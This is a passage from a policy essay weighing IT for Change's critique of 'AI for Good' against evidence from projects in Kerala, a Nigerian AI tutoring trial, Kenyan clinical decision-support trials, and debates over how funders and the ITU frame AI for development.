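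| Labour: disclosure | Disclosure of working conditions along the whole supply chain | Deployment without verifiable disclosure | Yes |
| Labour: status | Minimum wage, social security, safety and bargaining rights for all AI workers | Using the type of contract to deny protection | Yes |
| Labour: liability | Joint liability for lead firms and subcontractors | Lead firms passing on all responsibility | Baseline only |
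| Labour: health | Exposure limits, psychological care, right to refuse harmful tasks | Dependence on traumatic work without enforceable safeguards | Partly |
| Labour: organising | Right to organise; compulsory consultation | Restricting organisation; introducing AI without meaningful consultation | Yes |
| Labour: skills and jobs | Training in transferable skills; firms report expected job losses | Public money for narrow, short-term training; large job losses without assessment and mitigation | Partly |
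| Labour: sharing value | Trade and tax reform to benefit countries that supply labour | Offshore work without minimum standards and fair sharing of value | Partly |
| Ecology: assessment | Assessment over the whole life cycle | Development or deployment without one | Yes |
| Ecology: footprint | Classification by resource use, with thresholds | Exceeding the thresholds | No |
| Ecology: disclosure | Public, audited figures on energy, water and materials | Systems without verifiable figures; green claims based on incomplete methods | Yes |
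| Ecology: local resources | Prior assessment; community participation | Diverting essential resources without public purpose; building without informed consent | Partly |
| Ecology: limits | Full-cost accounting; the polluter pays | Reliance on voluntary commitments alone; infrastructure that breaks defined limits | No |
| Ecology: cross-border effects | Rules for supply chains; fair sharing of benefits | None | No |
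| Democracy: elections | Disclosure of targeting, funding and origin of content | Deepfakes or highly targeted messages meant to mislead, suppress participation or influence results | Baseline only |
| Democracy: surveillance and war | Necessity, proportionality and independent oversight | Mass surveillance; civilian AI reused for surveillance or war; autonomous weapons | Partly |
| Democracy: platforms | Transparency, audits and redress | Systematic amplification of misinformation; designs that reward harmful or polarising content | No |
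| Democracy: personal data | No political profiling; no concentrated control of information | Using sensitive data for political profiling or manipulation | Partly |

Six headings seem ready for a legislature to use. Most require a company to disclose something or follow a procedure, which an inspector can check. Joint liability would also be valuable, because a worker could claim full compensation from the company at the top of the chain. The matching red line is weaker. It only forbids lead firms from passing on "all" responsibility, so a firm that kept a token share would not cross it.

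None of the 29 red lines contains a number, and this omission matters most for ecology. The section on binding ecological limits gives no limit, and its first baseline nearly repeats an earlier one on community participation. A method for setting local limits would have helped. A single global figure would make little sense, because a data centre's water use matters more in a dry district than in a wet one. The election rule is too broad, because it would ban highly targeted messages designed to "influence electoral outcomes", which is the aim of every campaign message.

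The labour rules relate most directly to AI for Good. Shobhit S. and Sanjay write that Indian programmes encouraging small firms to organise data labelling are often called "AI for social good". They describe much of the labelling work as repetitive and poorly paid, with little chance of advancement, which explains the red line against public money for narrow training.

National laws might only move the problem to another country. Shobhit S. and Sanjay report that after lawsuits and publicity over content moderation in Kenya, Meta shifted the work to Ghana and kept similar practices. On the day of the roundtable, Gurumurthy spoke on a panel about a multilateral agreement to enforce red lines (IT for Change, 2026). Such an agreement seems unlikely soon. During its G20 presidency, South Africa tried to bring labour and mineral extraction into AI governance, but Shobhit S. and Sanjay report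 that objections from advanced economies weakened the proposals.

### Accepted uses and the Kerala Food Platform

Gurumurthy and Merrin Muhammad Ashraf drafted IT for Change's reply to the UN technology envoy's 2024 survey, the AI Opportunity Scan. They welcomed AI's potential for the SDGs and asked for public research funding, a binding framework that respects countries' rights over data, and reform of intellectual property. These conditions concern money and ownership, and none confines AI to particular sectors. The reply's favourable tone partly reflects the survey's one-sided questions.

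Two projects in Kerala show more clearly what IT for Change wants. The Kerala Food Platform is a digital marketplace owned by the state government, and IT for Change sits on an expert committee that advises the agency developing it. Gurumurthy described it in IT for Change's *Submission to the FAO Global Forum on Food Security and Nutrition* (2024). The government wants to connect farmers' cooperatives across the state and use AI to forecast supply and demand. Under the rules Gurumurthy recommends, private companies would get no raw or personal data and could use anonymised data only for specified purposes. Kerala would need a new law for this. She writes that India's national government prefers open data sharing with large agricultural companies.

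The pilot took place at a cooperative bank with more than 1,000 members, about half of them active. In December 2022 it launched a shopping app that traces produce back to the farm, and by January 60–70 households in nearby towns had joined. Gurumurthy called the pilot successful, but wrote that it had "not progressed enough to measure its impact". There is therefore no evidence yet on whether farmers earn more.

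Two of the 2020 criteria conflict in the platform. Keeping the value of data with farmers requires a central database about them, which Gurumurthy acknowledges is a privacy risk. The state agency planned a trusteeship system to manage that risk but had not yet designed it.

The FAO's form also asked whether any of the main participants had opposed the project. Gurumurthy answered "Not applicable", although elsewhere in the form she describes national policies that work against the project. Readers of her own writing on depoliticisation would expect more here, for example on what private traders thought of a state-owned competitor.

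### The English assessment software

IT for Change built the second project itself. Indian schools tend to neglect spoken English because written work is easier to mark and classes are large, according to IT for Change's *Open Decentralized AI-based Assessments for English language teachers in government schools*. The software helps teachers assess speech in three steps:

1. Whisper, a speech recognition model, turns a recording of the pupil into text.
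2. Other language tools measure vocabulary and find and classify grammatical errors.
3. Rules written by IT for Change's programmers and language specialists turn these results into recommendations for the teacher, who can adjust the rules.

The software runs on a modern desktop computer with 8 GB of memory. A school can load it from a USB stick and needs the internet only once, to install a supporting program. Recordings can stay in the school, and no supplier can raise the price or cut off the service. This meets much of the four criteria, including some local control over what counts as good work.

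OpenAI released Whisper under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it for free. The dependence on large companies that Gurumurthy and Bharthur saw in open models is mild here, because OpenAI receives no money or data from the schools and cannot withdraw their copies. IT for Change still relies on OpenAI for improvements, and in January 2025 it was replacing one version of Whisper with a more efficient one.

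IT for Change intends to eventually release the software as free and open source. One obstacle is the grammar corrector, whose licence forbids commercial use. IT for Change calls this component free and open source, but the usual definitions do not allow such a restriction, so the complete package would not qualify until someone replaced the corrector.

With support from Kerala's education department, IT for Change tried the software in "a small number" of government schools. It said the results in helping teachers improve their teaching were "encouraging". It did not give the number of schools or pupils, or report how often the software's marks matched teachers' own, how much time the software saved or whether pupils' English improved.

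The first thing to establish is whether the software's results match teachers' marking. The grammar tool may report a mistake the child did not make if Whisper mistranscribes accented speech, and it will miss a real mistake if Whisper corrects a broken sentence. Two teachers could mark the same recordings independently, and IT for Change could then compare the software's results with theirs. It has previously worked with a regional English institute to evaluate the listening, speaking, reading and writing of pupils using a separate English language lab in Kerala (IT for Change, 2023).

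Taken literally, the 2026 red lines could keep this software out of schools. They forbid any system that lacks either an ecological assessment of its whole life cycle or verifiable information on labour conditions along its supply chain. IT for Change's description of the software includes neither, and only OpenAI could supply much of the information for Whisper. Gurumurthy and Bharthur had warned that rules aimed at the most capable models condemn smaller developers "to failure or stagnation" if they apply to everyone. Shobhit S. and Sanjay would vary approval requirements according to a system's use of resources, which might reduce the ecological paperwork for a small school project, but their labour disclosure rule has no exemption for small developers.

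## Where supporters of AI for Good disagree, and what the evidence shows

Supporters of AI for Good begin their case with people who have no doctor, tutor or confidant. Some share Gurumurthy's worry about who owns AI but want people to use it while governments work on that problem. If Gurumurthy is right, each new user makes the problem harder to solve.

### The supporters' case

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) describes its AI for Good summit as the UN's leading platform for "identifying, showcasing and scaling real-world AI solutions". It says AI is already improving health care, education, food security and disaster response. According to ITU's *Geneva Digital Week unites the world to harness AI for humanity* (2026), the July 2026 summit and a parallel forum drew more than 12,000 participants from 177 countries. The ITU also launched an AI Skills Coalition, which has 70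 partners and offers more than 200 courses in 13 languages. With Google and the musician will.i.am, the agency is teaching AI and robotics to thousands of students and teachers.

Counts of courses and delegates do not show whether anyone's health or schooling improved. ITU does not ignore ownership, though. Its summit speech *Trustworthy GENIE.AI as an Open Source Foundation for Public Sector GenAI* (2026) listed digital sovereignty and interoperability (getting systems to work together) among developing countries' concerns. The speaker said that building in trustworthiness could address all of them. Gurumurthy sees sovereignty as a matter of bargaining power, which good engineering cannot provide.

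Payal Arora, a digital anthropologist at Utrecht University, makes a stronger case because it starts with users. In *Why the Global South can't afford tech pessimism*, an interview with the development magazine D+C, Arora describes how Afghan women shut out of education and public life by the Taliban use chatbots to learn and to feel heard. Gay people in countries that criminalise homosexuality can ask a chatbot whether their feelings are normal. Children can get some help with homework when their parents can't provide it or afford a tutor. Arora accepts that these tools make things up but thinks they are better than no support, and calls pessimism "a privilege for those who can afford to despair".

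Arora also thinks that too few companies hold too much power, and calls efforts to depend less on American firms "urgent and overdue". Arora and Gurumurthy therefore disagree largely about what should come first. One of Arora's own examples shows why ownership sometimes has to be addressed early. A gay man who confides in a chatbot leaves a record with a company, and in some countries that record could endanger his life. Arora makes the benefit conditional on data security, so who holds the data and which governments can demand it matter from the first conversation.

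An essay on "possibilism" in Bot Populi takes a third position. The essay began as a talk at IT for Change's conference in November 2025. The term comes from the economist Albert Hirschman, who looked for small openings for change and distrusted both despair and universal solutions. The essay agrees that a few companies dominate AI but objects that talk of "data colonialism" hides how much room countries still have to act. Much of the world's data is scattered, incompatible or not yet collected, so people can still decide when to share it and on what terms.

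The writer advises governments to ask first which sectors employ the most people, what skills those sectors lack and how to pay for building them, and only then whether AI would help. AI for Good starts with the technology and looks for uses, so this advice is hardly a defence of it. The writer does, however, credit poor countries with more bargaining power than Gurumurthy and Korjan do.

### Who supplies a service that works

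The World Bank's study of AI tutoring in Nigeria is good evidence that a company's product can help poor pupils. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025), by De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, reports a six-week randomised trial run in nine public secondary schools in Benin City in June and July 2024, with money from the Mastercard Foundation. About half of the eligible pupils, who were mostly 15, volunteered, and the researchers chose participants from the volunteers by lottery. Twice a week after school, pairs of pupils shared a computer and practised English with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4. Teachers supplied the opening prompts and kept the pupils on task.

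Pupils who won a place scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than those who did not, enough to move an average pupil to about the 59th percentile. They also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher in the regular end-of-year exam, which covered much more than the sessions had. Girls gained the most, and pupils with better marks or from better-off homes gained more than others.

De Simone and colleagues equate the improvement with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. That figure is large partly because pupils there learn little in an ordinary year. The programme also gave pupils up to 18 hours of extra supervised practice, so the trial does not show how much of the gain came from the chatbot. The researchers' projection for a full school year, 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations, is much less reliable because it assumes that pupils would keep improving at the same rate. San Martin and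 Sajid (2025) reproduced every exhibit in the paper for a World Bank review, also titled *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*. Their work confirms the calculations but does not resolve these questions about the trial's design.

The evidence from Kenya is more mixed. Penda Health runs low-cost private clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with three years of training and a supervised internship. Its AI Consult tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during a visit, but the officer makes every decision. The tool shows green for no concern, yellow for advice, and red for a warning the officer must read before going on.

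In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 visits in 15 clinics, where Penda had given the tool, AI Consult, to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. Doctors rated a sample of the records without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors in the group with AI Consult. Only about 38 per cent of patients answered a follow-up eight days later. Among them, 3.8 per cent of the AI Consult group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI paid for the study, selected the doctors who rated the records and took part in the analysis.

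A second trial was more independent of OpenAI. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no role in the research. Kenyan family physicians judged the diagnoses and treatment plans better in the group with AI Consult, which cost 4 cents a patient. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in that group and 2.0 per cent in the other.

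The NPR report *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (Michigan Public, 2026) described this result as a 23 per cent decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool. The 23 per cent is the reduction in the odds of failure after Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, and the plausible range ran from a 45 per cent reduction to an 8 per cent increase. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. AI Consult has improved clinicians' recorded decisions, but nobody has yet shown that it improves patients' health.

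Penda's management also mattered a great deal. In the first month of the 2025 study, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4 per cent and could have been due to chance. It grew after Penda began coaching clinicians and showing them how they compared with colleagues. Several years earlier, Penda had combined simple electronic reminders, which used no AI, with other efforts to improve quality. Within a year, the share of care that followed national guidelines rose from about 40 per cent, the national baseline, to over 90 per cent. Those reminders covered few conditions, so Korom and colleagues had good reason to want something broader. But to decide whether AI is necessary, as Gurumurthy and Bharthur propose, a public body would need to know how much a clinic can achieve without it.

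Neither the Nigerian nor the Kenyan study measured dependence on a supplier. De Simone and colleagues count a free chatbot as an advantage over teaching software that charges for each pupil, but Microsoft decides how long Copilot stays free. They did not test what schools would do if Microsoft began to charge, or whether another chatbot would have taught English equally well.

In Kenya the risk of entrenchment seems fairly small, at least for the model itself. Korom and colleagues describe a tool that would work with any general model, and the full instructions given to GPT-4o are public. OpenAI does not control Penda's access to patients the way a travel platform controls a small hotel's access to guests. Penda may find it harder to leave EasyClinic, whose proprietary record system contains the notes and runs the tool. Gurumurthy's concern may therefore apply more to EasyClinic, an ordinary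 software supplier, than to OpenAI.

Saagu Baagu, a project in the Indian state of Telangana, raises a similar problem. More than 7,000 chilli farmers took part, and Gurumurthy and Merrin Muhammad Ashraf asked for studies of its social and environmental effects. Their request is reasonable because higher yields could come with heavier water use or losses for neighbours outside the project. To assess farmers' dependence, a study would also have to track what they pay, who keeps their records and whether they can take those records to another adviser.

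Penda could directly test how much it depends on its current supplier. During the 2025 study, the tool also ran silently for clinicians who did not have access to it and recorded the warnings they would have seen. Penda could run a rival model silently on the same notes and have doctors compare the two sets of warnings. If a cheaper or open model did equally well and switching took a few weeks, the choice of supplier would matter little there. If the record system made switching impractical, or quality fell sharply, Gurumurthy would have a documented case of entrenchment in a useful programme.

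### Framing and depoliticisation

Funders help decide what counts as a social problem for AI. *Funding AI for Good* (Lin, Kawakami and colleagues, 2025) analyses 19 calls for proposals and 16 grant announcements from 23 funders in rich countries, for programmes worth about $410 million in total. It sorts the themes in these documents along a range from "techno-centric", where technology comes first, to "balanced", where funders also ask for knowledge of the people and place concerned.

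The researchers found many programmes that took AI's usefulness for granted or left outside involvement until late, and many that questioned the technology or involved the people affected. A Microsoft announcement called AI a "game changer" for humanitarian work without saying which of the relief organisations' problems it could solve. Google's AI Impact Challenge asked applicants to find partners and experts for implementation, when the main choices would already have been made. By contrast, the Mozilla Foundation asked whether AI could help with environmental justice at all. A Wellcome prize for mental health research in Africa required teams to include people who had lived with mental illness, and community engagement counted for 10 per cent of an application's score.

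This evidence supports Gurumurthy's criticism of some programmes but not of the whole field. Lin and colleagues do not report how many documents fell at each end of their range, so their work cannot show that most funding is techno-centric. They state that they began from the view that AI partnerships involve unequal power. They also judge balance largely by how far a community takes part. Gurumurthy's standard is stricter, and a project that consulted villagers at every stage could still fail it by leaving a company owning the model. Microsoft's environmental programme included time on the company's own cloud service, which is closer to the entrenchment that concerns her.

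Iazzolino and Stremlau (2024) go further in *AI for social good and the corporate capture of global development*. They place the movement in the history of ICT for development, as Gurumurthy's own work would suggest, and argue that large technology companies use it to gain authority over development policy and find new sources of rent, meaning income from controlling something others need. They say these companies depoliticise data collection and place themselves between citizens and the state. This argument about power and legitimacy does not settle whether the Nigerian pupils learned more English, since a company could gain political influence even from a programme that works very well.

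The most public dispute concerned the ITU summit. Abeba Birhane, who leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, gave a keynote there on 8 July 2025 titled "AI for social good: the new face of technosolutionism". Digital Watch's *AI for social good* (2025) summarises it as arguing that algorithmic systems consistently harm marginalised people, with welfare systems as a main example. In *AI for Good [Appearance?]* (2025), Birhane writes that the organisers demanded changes only two hours before the talk, after having the abstract for over a month and the slides for a week.

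Birhane told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the organisers wanted her to remove references to Palestine and Israel, change "genocide" to "war crimes" and drop a slide accusing Meta of illegally downloading data (Goudarzi, 2025, *AI for good, with caveats*). She agreed to much of this but refused to remove a slide that read "No AI for War Crimes" and carried the logos of Microsoft, Amazon, Google Cloud, Palantir and Cisco. The organisers suggested adding hundreds of other logos so that the slide would not single out those companies. They then told her to withdraw, but changed their minds about ten minutes later.

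This account of the negotiations comes from Birhane. A UN agency might have wanted to avoid a dispute between member states on its stage, which could explain the requests about Gaza but not the objections to the Meta slide or the logos. If Birhane's account is accurate, this is the clearest example of depoliticisation in the debate, because the organisers tried to remove company names from an argument about what those companies do. The ITU did, however, invite a critic whose talk had an openly critical title, and it let her speak.

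Birhane also counted 82 speakers on the summit's main stage, of whom 37 came from industry, five from universities and three from civil society organisations. The count shows who had the chance to define "good", but not what each speaker said. Neither the count nor the censorship dispute is evidence of whether a particular health or education project helped people.

A funder could test whether the framing of a call for proposals changes results by randomly assigning applicants to one of two versions. The standard version would invite proposals for using AI. The other would describe a problem, let the affected community redefine it, and fund solutions without AI as well. Researchers could then compare who controlled the projects, how many rejected AI, and what happened to the people they were meant to help. If the results were similar, Gurumurthy's criticism would still apply to the funders'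 language but would matter less for development. If communities with a real choice often chose something other than AI, the standard version would have concealed a political decision.

### The cost and control of a public alternative

The figures on data centres and chips in Gurumurthy and Chami's March 2026 essay show why few countries can train a leading model. But most development programmes only need to run one, which is now cheap, and the price of a given level of performance has been falling fast.

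Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so even at 4 cents a visit the model would cost it about $16,000 a year. If the price of equally good advice fell tenfold, it would cost about $1,600. A health ministry could afford this far more easily than Gurumurthy and Chami's comparison of chip prices with income per person implies.

Even if access is cheap, a ministry that uses a company's system does not own it and depends on the company's terms. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offer more independence because a ministry can keep its copy whatever the developer later decides. The best of them come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the leading models. A ministry would still rely on those companies for improvements, much as IT for Change relies on OpenAI for new versions of the speech recognition model it uses.

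At these prices, a ministry might well spend more on staff and machines to run its own model than it would save in fees. The case for a public system therefore rests mainly on control over records and rules. Low prices also help the public system's commercial rivals. Arora warns that governments put great effort into infrastructure and too little into users, who will return to commercial tools if the public ones are awkward to use. The same risk applies to IT for Change's work in Kerala, and the organisation has not yet published figures on continued use.

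Owning buildings and hardware may not help much either. The essay on possibilism reports that data centres in north-eastern Brazil bring limited benefits to local people. It also cites research in North Africa, where governments hired the Chinese company Huawei to build and run data centres in the name of digital sovereignty. The economic benefits are doubtful unless governments also plan for local firms and universities to learn from the work.

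Smaller systems look more promising, and people who otherwise disagree support them. Arora praises Lelapa AI, a company that builds African-language tools that need only modest computing power. Birhane doubts that generative AI does more good than harm, but told Goudarzi that small models, built for a purpose and managed with small communities, "might serve some good". Gurumurthy's Local AI resembles what both describe. A small model can transcribe speech or check grammar, though it may be less suited to a clinic that treats every kind of illness.

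A more serious objection to public AI is that it can strengthen a state that spies on its citizens. The India Stack, a government-run set of digital services, includes identity checks, payments, data storage and the sharing of health records. An official who could link these records would know a great deal about a person, and citizens cannot leave their government as easily as they can close an account. Discussing dependence on the United States, Arora says that any entity with highly concentrated power tends to abuse it, a concern that applies equally to a ministry.

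In their 2026 Bot Populi essay, Gurumurthy and Chami ask for "clear public and corporate accountability safeguards" based on international human rights law. They recognise that governments need limits too, but do not say who would enforce those limits against an unwilling government. Gurumurthy's earlier proposals for independent oversight and for authority at several levels go further but have the same problem.

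Technical design can offer some protection that does not depend on officials' goodwill. IT for Change's English software can keep recordings on a school's own computer, so a ministry has no central store of them to search. The Kerala Food Platform needs a central database, so its planned trusteeship system will have to provide much more of the protection.

A fair trial of a public alternative would run for several years alongside a commercial service, with published figures for the full cost, including staff, and for how many people kept using each service when they had a free choice. It would also need a record of every official request for data and which ones the overseers refused. Gurumurthy's proposal would pass its two hardest tests if users stayed with the public service and the overseers stopped a ministry from getting records it wanted.
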